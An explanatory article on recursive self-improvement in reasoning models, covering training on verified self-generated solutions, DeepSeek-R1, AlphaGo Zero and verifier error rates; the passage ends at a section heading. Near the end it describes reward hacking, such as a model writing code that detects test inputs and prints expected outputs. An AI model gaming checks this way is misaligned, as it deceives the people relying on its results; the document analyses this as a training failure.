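# Recursive self-improvement in reasoning models: training on their own solutions, error correction and self-reflection

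## The argument and its background

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system improves itself in ways that also make it better at producing the next improvement. For decades it was a thought experiment that didn't concern any particular system. That changed in late 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Some researchers argued that such models could improve themselves repeatedly. Their successors would train on the solutions they find, their ability to correct mistakes would let them carry out long research projects, and their reflection on failures would show what to fix next. Other researchers accept most of this argument but doubt that the process speeds up.

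### What a reasoning model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks a fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to make the fragment that came next in the text more probable.

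A model might be asked to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. If it has to answer at once, it can put only a fixed amount of computation into each fragment of text it produces, and it may well give a plausible wrong number. If it writes the steps down first, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. The multiples of 3 add up to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 to 1,050, which makes 2,733. But this total counts the multiples of 15 twice, so their sum, 315, must be subtracted, which leaves 2,418. Written working of this kind is called a chain of thought, and this one includes the correction of a mistake, the double counting.

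Ordinary language models can produce a chain of thought when a user asks for one. Reasoning models get much better at it through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the sum, and five of them end in the correct answer, 2,418. A simple program compares each final number with the known answer and rewards those five. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make reasoning like that in the five rewarded attempts more likely, and reasoning like that in the other eleven less likely. Repeating this over a very large number of problems is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For programming tasks, automatic tests replace the known answer. The method doesn't require anyone to write model solutions, but it does require problems whose answers a machine can check. The check is also fairly crude, because an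 attempt that reaches 2,418 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results of this approach to mid-2023. He says OpenAI has tried to reward only the outcome and leave the chain of thought alone, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He also reports that newer models have become much more capable even without written reasoning, so some problems that once needed slow answers can now be answered quickly. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a single system that responds quickly to some requests and thinks longer about others. By 2026 the reward stage was typically one of several in training. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the Chinese model GLM-5 went through this stage after training on worked examples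 and before further rounds of reinforcement learning on agent tasks and general ones.

### Five premises

The argument that reasoning models could improve themselves recursively has no canonical statement, but it seems to need five premises.

1. **More thinking time solves problems that quick answers miss.** The sum above is a small case. On harder problems the working may run to many pages and include several abandoned approaches.
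2. **Checked solutions can train a better model.** The attempts that reached 2,418 become training material, and the next model reaches such answers more often or with less working. (Spending computation to get better answers and then training a model to give them directly goes by the name of amplification and distillation.)
3. **A model that repairs its mistakes can carry out long tasks, including AI research.** One uncorrected slip can ruin a task with hundreds of steps. A model that goes back to 2,733 and finds the overlap can carry on where another would build on the wrong number.
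4. **A model that diagnoses its failures can direct its own improvement.** If it keeps failing on overlapping sets, and can identify that pattern, it could propose the practice problems or the changes in training that would help.
5. **Each generation strengthens the next, so the gains compound.** The better model finds better solutions, works longer without derailing and diagnoses more accurately, and all of this goes into a successor that does the same again.

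Premises 2 to 4 describe abilities that researchers can test on a single model or a single round of training. Premise 5 is about how rounds relate to one another, and it can fail while the other premises hold. For example, each model might learn from its predecessor's checked solutions and score higher, while the gain halves each round, from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain would never reach 20 points. If rounds came at equal intervals and each added 10 points, progress would be steady but would not accelerate.

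A model might also become very good at problems with checkable answers while getting no better at choosing which experiments to run. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, makes this objection in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), arguing that getting better at some things falls far short of getting better at building yourself. The loop might also depend on outside resources. If each round took twice the computing power of the last, the loop would stop when the money ran out, however good the models were at training one another.

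### Who made the argument, and how firmly

The best-known statement of the second premise came from outside the companies. In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had long written about how AI improves with scale, argued in an online comment that a company builds a model like o1 in large part "to generate training data for the next model", and only partly to sell it. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, quoted the core of the comment on 16 January. In Branwen's account, every problem that o1 solves becomes a data point for training its successor, o3. Even a session that reaches the right answer after many wrong turns is useful, because the wrong turns can be removed to leave a clean solution.

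Branwen thought the training step mattered more than the thinking time. Letting a model search longer raises its score quickly, he wrote, but the gain soon levels off, and further improvement requires a smarter model that searches in better places. The longer searches produce the data to train that model. His precedent was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose successors kept getting stronger by learning from their own games. If he was right, a company might do better to keep its strongest model private and use it to train other models than to sell access to it.

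He held this less firmly than many who repeated it. He was trying to work out what people at OpenAI believed from public results and the mood of its staff. In an edit to the comment, he said he did not think OpenAI had built human-level general intelligence or was about to. He also allowed that training in the style of o1 might be a trick that lifts benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace. "Real far transfer", meaning improvement on tasks quite unlike the ones in training, would change his mind. So the comment supports premises 1 and 2 and leaves premise 5 conditional.

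OpenAI confirmed a version of the practice seven months later. At the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a researcher said that the company had used o3 to write a "high-quality synthetic curriculum" for the new model, and that this interaction between generations "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". The transcript, *LIVE* (2025), identifies him only as Sebastian, but he was presumably Sébastien Bubeck, whom OpenAI's announcement of the event, *Release of GPT-5* (2025), lists among the presenters. His statement is first-hand evidence that one model helped to train the next, but it differs somewhat from what Branwen described. He spoke of material written to teach complex topics and did not mention solutions that had passed a check. He also gave no figure for how much the material helped, and he described the loop as something still to come.

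Two months before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the phrase that people now quote most often, "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in *The Gentle Singularity*. He was referring to researchers who use AI tools to do AI research faster, and he conceded in the same sentence that this "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code". As evidence of the faster research, he cited scientists' reports of being two or three times more productive than before.

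OpenAI has since become more committed to recursive self-improvement. Altman had earlier told the writer Nate Silver that self-improving AI was "really scary" and that OpenAI was not pursuing it. The forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* highlighted the remark, which appears in Silver's book *On the Edge*. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that OpenAI focuses its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Based on internal results, he has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into that phase. He also thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,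 put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. These forecasts come from people with access to unpublished evidence and a stake in the outcome, and it is hard for outsiders to judge how much weight to give them.

### Good, Yudkowsky and the older argument

The idea behind premise 5 dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, he wrote, and the first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), collects this passage and some thirty later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and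 may have coined it. He imagined a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself, and expected true recursion only once it had reached considerable general intelligence.

Good's step from "could design better machines" to "explosion" relies on an unstated assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis in 2010. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a smarter designer may make smaller advances than its predecessor did. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good directly, arguing that with diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop, the explosion may not follow even when machines do all the designing.

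The argument based on reasoning models rests on weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky's did. A model that solves a million problems produces a million pieces of training data even if it doesn't understand how it works. The process is also less obviously *self*-improvement, because the model that benefits is a new one, and so far people have run the training. The five premises require only what the forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In the "hard" kind, a system rebuilds its own design and keeps its memories and goals.

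### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The terminology of recursive self-improvement is used inconsistently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found a vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play", "self-evolve") that lumps together fundamentally different ambitions. At least three definitions of recursive self-improvement circulate in the public debate.

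The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement counts any contribution AI makes to further AI progress. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, attribute this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and to Elon Musk, among others. Willison (2026) files posts under the term and defines it similarly, as "when AI systems help train their successors". GPT-5 qualifies by this standard, as do many earlier models, since engineers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next. Cunningham and colleagues object that a definition this broad would cover almost any technology, because people have always used tools to make better tools.

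Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a much stricter definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserving the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They add that "we are not there yet". They say that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that people are still much better at choosing goals. Clark uses the term more flexibly in a newsletter that Cunningham quotes, where he distinguishes a "maximalist" version, which requires full autonomy, from a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity begins to compound.

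The third definition concerns the strength of the loop. Lambert requires it to be closed, with models producing further models, to amplify itself, with each model yielding a bigger improvement than the last, and to keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Cunningham and colleagues care about the same property but prefer to drop the disputed term, so they ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In September 2026 they tentatively concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it appeared to be growing stronger.

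Autonomy and strength need not occur together. An AI system might design its successor with no human help even though each generation was harder to improve than the one before, which would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but fail Lambert's test. Progress might also accelerate while people still chose every research direction. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies the term recursive self-improvement to models that keep learning after their release. OpenAI treats it as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI", with an automated "research intern" already at work, people still setting the priorities and "full RSI" some way off.

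Because the term has so many meanings, people can agree on the facts and still contradict each other about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The Los Angeles Times put the question to two academics in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, and gave the example of models writing code for their successors. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defined it as AI designing the next version of itself, then the next, and so on. He said Anthropic was getting closer and closer to that. Thickstun's example is consistent with Aguirre's assessment.

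Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement had begun long before that. Under Favaro and Clark's, it has not begun, because people still direct the work. Under the third, the estimate alone is not enough to decide, because a company can also speed up by buying more computers. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, sceptics raised this objection, arguing that Anthropic's spending on computing power had been growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

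Better definitions would still not end every dispute. Lambert and Pachocki both think models have become central to building the next models, but they expect different results. Lambert expects friction to reduce the gains, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Pachocki expects further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years, from systems that increasingly drive their own development.

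## Training the next model on solved problems

The argument's second premise is that checked solutions can train a better model. It relies on a procedure called a data flywheel, in which a model's selected outputs become training data for a better model, which then produces better data. The basic version has six steps.

1. Collect problems whose answers a machine can check, such as sums with known results or programming tasks with tests.
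2. Have the current model attempt each problem many times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. Run the check on every attempt.
4. Discard the failures and keep the successes, usually up to some maximum per problem.
5. Train a model to write the attempts that remain.
6. Put the new model in place of the old one and start again.

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.95 to the power of 64, or just under 4%. So the model has about a 96% chance of at least one success, and an average of about three. Step 5 can then train its successor on a solution that the model rarely finds in one try.

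The chance of finding at least one correct solution falls quickly as problems get harder. With 64 attempts, it is 47% at a solve rate of 1% and only 6% at 0.1%. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. At a solve rate of 90%, 64 attempts give about 58 correct solutions to an easy problem that the model hardly needs to practise, which is why step 4 usually sets a maximum.

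### Where the new information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from text it wrote itself. Without the check it can't, at least on average, and a short calculation shows why. For a given problem, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the attempt y. Training on y adjusts the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), which is the direction that raises the (log) probability of y fastest. If the attempts come from the model's own distribution and nobody filters them, the average adjustment is

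Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Training on each attempt moves the weights to make that attempt more likely, and on average these changes cancel out. In any finite sample they cancel imperfectly, so the model drifts at random, and over many generations this drift can contribute to model collapse. Meta seems to have run into something like this with its Llama 3.1 models. According to *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the company reported that its largest model got worse when it trained on its own unfiltered outputs.

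Now add the check. Let r(y) be 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let s be the model's solve rate, which is Σ p(y) r(y). The average adjustment becomes

Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = ∇s.

So training on the correct attempts moves the weights, on average, in the direction that raises the solve rate. This is the standard "policy gradient" of reinforcement learning. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same derivation to justify an early version of this training loop.

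The calculation gives the direction of the first small step. If training continues on the same batch of correct attempts, it heads for a definite target:

q(y) = p(y) r(y) / s.

The target distribution is the model's own distribution conditioned on being correct. Say the model solves a problem by one method in 4% of attempts and by another in 1%, and fails in the remaining 95%. In the target distribution, the two methods have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and failures have a probability of zero. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the same distribution differently, as one of the two steps of a statistical method called expectation-maximization.

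The new information comes from the answer key or the tests used to check solutions, which the model did not write. The amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between p, the model's distribution over solutions, and q, the same distribution restricted to solutions that pass the check. This equals log₂(1/s), where s is the solve rate. It is about 4.3 bits for a problem with a 5% solve rate, 1 bit at 50%, and zero for a problem the model always solves.

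The formula also shows two weaknesses in the method. Any solution with zero probability under p still has zero probability under q, and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is kept along with the good. The formula also guarantees nothing about problems outside the training set. The training loop is useful only if habits that lead to success on the practice problems carry over to new ones, which only experiments can show.

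### AlphaGo Zero

The most impressive loop of this general kind is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind built in 2017 and that learned to play the board game Go. Branwen used Go as the precedent for o1. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a fuller account in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in February 2025, where he describes AlphaGo Zero as a case of repeated amplification and distillation.

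AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that takes a board position and estimates how likely a skilled player would be to choose each possible move and how likely the player whose turn it is would be to win. The network can choose a move on its own, somewhat like a person playing by intuition. The program finds better moves than the network would alone by searching, which is slower. It explores moves and countermoves, guided by the network's estimates, and runs the network thousands of times before choosing a move.

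Distillation puts some of that benefit back into the network. Two copies of the searching program play each other 25,000 times. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and which player went on to win from each position. The improved network guides a new search, which plays better than the last and so provides better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would do. By then its Elo rating with search was 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. (A 400-point lead means the stronger player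 should win about ten games for each one it loses.) Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

These ratings are evidence for the second premise, but they also show that distillation was incomplete, since search still added more than 2,000 Elo points to the network's rating at the end of training. Go suits the loop unusually well because the rules determine who won and self-play never runs out of new positions, yet improvement still levelled off.

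### Ord's version for language models

Ord proposes that a lab could do the same with a language model. It would amplify an ordinary model, such as GPT-4o, by letting it reason at length, as o1 does. It would then train a second model to give the amplified model's final answers directly, without the hidden reasoning. If that worked, the second model would be more capable than the first without using more computation per answer. The lab could then let the second model reason at length, train a third on its answers, and so on. Each cycle might take much less time than the time between major pre-training runs.

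He says "it is not at all clear whether this would work." The process might plateau quickly, or each new model might need many more parameters than the last to hold what it had learned. The steps might take too long, there might be too many of them, or the engineering obstacles might take years to overcome. He sees AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept.

Ord would train the next model on the answer alone, so that slow reasoning becomes fast intuition. Branwen would keep the working but cut out the wrong turns. Unlike Ord's scheme, most published methods keep the working and teach the model how to reason. Pachocki reports that OpenAI has made progress without written reasoning. Ord's kind of distillation would produce such progress, but so could better pre-training.

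DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried copying AlphaGo's method more literally but gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team split answers into steps, searched over the steps using a second model that estimated how promising each one was, and trained both models on the results. A text has exponentially more possible continuations than a Go position has legal moves, so the team capped the branching, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the second model at every step, and that model was hard to train well. The team found that search could still help a finished model answer questions, but using it to improve the model round after round "remains a significant challenge". Sampling whole attempts and checking only the result is simpler and has worked better.

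### The first versions in language models

Most later versions of this method derive from STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model until progress stopped.

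The gains were large for such a weak model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as a model thirty times larger that other researchers had trained to give the answers directly. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, it rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. A more informative comparison is with GPT-J trained on the answers alone, which scored 60.0% and 5.8%. Training on successful reasoning did better on both tests, even though it used only 87% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 29% of those in GSM8K.

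Zelikman and colleagues also ran into the loop's main difficulties. It stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because failed attempts provide no training signal. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and added that reasoning to the training data as if the model had produced it without the hint. This helped on CommonsenseQA, where the score without it was 68.8%, but made little difference on GSM8K. GPT-2, an even older model, was too weak to start the loop, even on simple addition. On a question with five options, a fifth of random guesses also pass the check, regardless of the reasoning that comes with them.

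A year later Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to larger models and harder problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Their method, ReST-EM, drops the hints because in early trials they produced many solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning. On new mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 for the larger, even though the larger model had less room to improve.

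Singh and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a human-written solution to each of about 5,000 questions, and another copy on a solution to each that the model had written itself. The self-written solutions worked better, which they suggest is because such solutions are closer to what the model already tends to write. They also tested whether repeating the loop achieves more than a bigger first round. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3% on the mathematics test, while two ordinary rounds reached 41% and three reached 41.9%. Repetition helped slightly in mathematics, but on the programming problems the second round made the model worse.

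Both teams went back to the original model each time they trained, so only data passed from one round to the next. Other researchers continue from the latest model, which is probably closer to what people imagine by self-improvement. *AdaSTaR* (2025), a paper on choosing problems for such loops, lists about as many published methods that restart from the original model as methods that continue from the latest one. When Singh and colleagues tried both, the results were similar on the kind of problem used in training, but the models that restarted generalised better to a different programming test.

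### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the most detailed account yet of how a company had built a competitive reasoning model. The company trained two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero started from a base model trained only to predict text and learned by reinforcement learning alone. R1, the model meant for users, went through several additional training stages and learned partly from R1-Zero's solutions.

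Reinforcement learning improves the model in very small steps. DeepSeek's algorithm scores 16 attempts at each question, then calculates each attempt's weight in the update by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the example of adding up the multiples of 3 and 5, where five of the sixteen attempts were right, each correct attempt would get a weight of about +1.5 and each wrong one about −0.7. If only one attempt had been right, its weight would have been nearly +4, so rare successes count for more. If all sixteen had succeeded, or all had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

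R1-Zero went through 10,400 such updates with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without being shown examples of how to reason, it learned to write longer solutions, check its work and go back over its mistakes, because attempts that did so were more often correct.

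However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model. They had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the correct and readable attempts, and used another DeepSeek model and human annotators to tidy them up. After training on these examples and a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote new solutions to a large set of problems. The team kept about 600,000 that were correct and free of mixed languages and other clutter. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, trained on the whole collection, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

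| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 50.0% |
| R1, first version | Thousands of tidied examples | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| R1, third version | 600,000 checked solutions and 200,000 other examples | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% |

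R1, often cited as proof that models can train their successors, shows that the method works at scale, but it is weak evidence that each generation reasons better than the one before. Judging by the scores, most of the gain in mathematics came from the first long run of reinforcement learning. Training on the 600,000 solutions added about four points on the AIME and one on LiveCodeBench, and some of that may be due to the other examples in the mix. The final model scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, and it did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). It mainly gained readable reasoning and skill at programming and general tasks, which made it a much better product.

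The final model solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt and 86.7% when it took the most common of many answers. For 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was correct. Another round of distillation could aim to make the model reliable on problems it solves only occasionally.

R1-Zero may have picked up some of its reasoning habits indirectly from OpenAI's models, because its base model had learned from web pages that included some of their answers. To test whether reinforcement learning needs such exposure, the team applied the same method to a 7-billion-parameter model from August 2024, the month before o1 came out. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the model's ordinary version. This is good evidence that the method can produce reasoning without a reasoning model to imitate, though at a much lower level than R1-Zero's.

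### Learning from oneself and learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek also used its collection of 800,000 examples to train six smaller models that other companies had released. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times the score of GPT-4o, and one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. After more than 10,000 updates, it scored 47.0%.

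So for a small model, copying a strong teacher took less compute and worked better than learning from its own attempts. But this isn't self-improvement, because the small models were catching up with an ability that R1 already had. If everyone did only this, the best model would never get any better. Guo and colleagues similarly write that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

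The literature often blurs the distinction between models that improve themselves and models that learn from a teacher. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without continuing human supervision, and it explicitly allows teacher models in the loop. That definition is reasonable for a survey of automation but too broad for the argument about recursive self-improvement, because an automated loop with a fixed teacher would normally stop improving near the teacher's level.

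Filtering out wrong answers matters less when a model trains on a larger model's solutions than when it trains on its own. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way of teaching small models to reason from a larger model's solutions. They tried numerous methods of removing wrong answers from the training data, and none helped significantly. The calculation above, in which everything depends on the filter, assumes that the attempts come from the model being trained. When they come from a teacher, the pulls don't cancel, because the teacher's distribution differs from the student's, so even unfiltered text moves the student towards the teacher. The student gets new information from the teacher's habits, and filtering only refines it, whereas a model that teaches itself improves because of the filter.

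Guha and colleagues also found that the model with the highest test scores is not always the best teacher. QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the tests. Trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

Costello and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about self-teaching because they designed their experiments to exclude other explanations. Their procedure, called Think, Prune, Train, has a model write ten solutions to each training problem and discards the wrong ones. The model then trains on a fixed number of the rest, at most one per problem. Each round replaces all of the previous round's data, so later models can't improve merely by training on more examples. The procedure uses neither a teacher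 nor reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Before | After | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, GSM8K | 41.9% | 57.6% | 4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters, GSM8K | 66.4% | 82.4% | 3 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, CodeContests (programming) | 0.90% | 1.14% | 4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters, CodeContests (programming) | 5.10% | 7.90% | 3 |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters also improved on GSM8K, from 78% to 91%, which put it ahead of GPT-4o. Most of the gains from training models on their own solutions came in the first round. The smallest model rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in that round, then took three more rounds to gain another five points. The test counted an answer as correct only if its format matched exactly, so part of the first jump may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts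 would succeed rose from 76% to 83% in the first round and then stayed there, so later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Costello and colleagues also compared sources of training data for the smallest model. With 2,000 examples, it reached 45.5% when trained on human-written solutions, 52.5% on its own, and 54.0% on those of the 9-billion-parameter model. With 4,000 examples, its own solutions did slightly better than the larger model's. The advantage of a teacher was therefore much smaller than in DeepSeek's experiment. This is probably because the larger Gemma model was only moderately better and solved the problems in much the same way, while R1's solutions contained long, self-correcting reasoning that the small models had hardly begun to learn.

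### What the leading companies have disclosed

DeepSeek is unusually open. Guha and colleagues point out that the training data for most of the strongest models is proprietary, with little or no public information about it. When Ord wrote in February 2025, he could cite only suggestions that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to train o3. The clearest confirmation since then is OpenAI's statement about the curriculum that o3 wrote for GPT-5. Meta's 2024 account of Llama 3.1 is more specific. According to Costello and colleagues' summary, data from the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, improved the two smaller ones, but the largest could benefit from its own outputs only after filtering.

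The practice also varies. DeepSeek says it deliberately left synthetic data out of the pre-training of R1's base model and used model-written solutions only in later stages. OpenAI has not said which stage of GPT-5's training used material from o3.

OpenAI used o3 to help train GPT-5, which turned out to be the better model. The argument for recursive self-improvement depends on older models helping to train better successors in this way, which is neither strict self-teaching nor a strong model teaching a weaker one. But GPT-5 could have been better for many other reasons, such as more computing power, a stronger base model or improved methods. To find out how much o3 contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same successor with and without o3's material.

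## Checking answers and finding new problems

In a data flywheel, the model writes the attempts but learns which ones are right only from the verifier. A verifier is whatever decides whether an output is good, such as a program, a proof checker, a person or another model. If the verifier makes mistakes, the model learns those too. The loop also needs a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty.

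### What each kind of check costs and misses

| Check | Cost of one check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A little computing, once someone has written the problem in a formal language | A valid proof of a statement that someone translated wrongly |
| Unit tests | A little computing, once someone has written the tests | Code that fails on cases outside the tests, or that only works on the tests |
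| Known final answer | Almost nothing, once someone knows the answer | A right answer from a guess or from bad reasoning |
| Rubric marked by a model | One or more runs of a large model | Whatever the marking model finds convincing |
| Real-world experiment | Minutes to years, often with staff and equipment | Flukes and measurement errors |

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the main risk is that the problem was translated incorrectly. Many questions can be checked only by experiment, which is slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made this point in an early 2025 essay. Reinforcement learning needs plentiful feedback, but a robot arm loading a dishwasher may take several minutes per attempt. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which would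 take a single arm about 50 years at five minutes each.

Most of the methods in the previous section check solutions against known final answers because this is easy, but it leaves the reasoning unchecked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often accept obviously flawed proofs written by others. A proof problem may also have no final answer to compare. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) adds that several rounds of training on solutions that reach the right answer by luck can make a model systematically worse.

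### How a small error rate fills the training set

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct solution but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong.

In general, let s be the model's solve rate, β the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts and α the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

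βs / (βs + α(1 − s)).

The table gives this share for a verifier that never rejects a correct solution (β = 1).

| Solve rate | 0.1% of wrong attempts accepted | 2% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% right | 98% right | 91% right |
| 5% | 98% | 72% | 34% |
| 1% | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 1% |

A verifier that works well on problems of medium difficulty can be nearly useless on the hardest ones, from which a model can learn the most.

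The effect of verifier errors over several rounds depends on whether they are random. Random errors slow improvement but don't stop it. If the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a random 2% of wrong ones, and each new model reproduces the accepted attempts exactly, then every round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 50. The odds go from 1:99 to about 1:2, and then to about 25:1.

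Systematic errors in checking persist when a model trains repeatedly on its own solutions. Suppose the model writes correct code in 1% of attempts, and in another 2% writes code that detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both kinds always pass the tests, so their ratio stays at 1:2 however many rounds of training the model goes through. The model ends up passing every test and cheating in two thirds of its attempts.

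Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. It is the typical failure of training on checked outputs, because the training reinforces any output that passes the check. It also occurs in agents that rewrite their own code. Pursuing reward may become a lasting trait in models.

### When a model can judge better than it can answer

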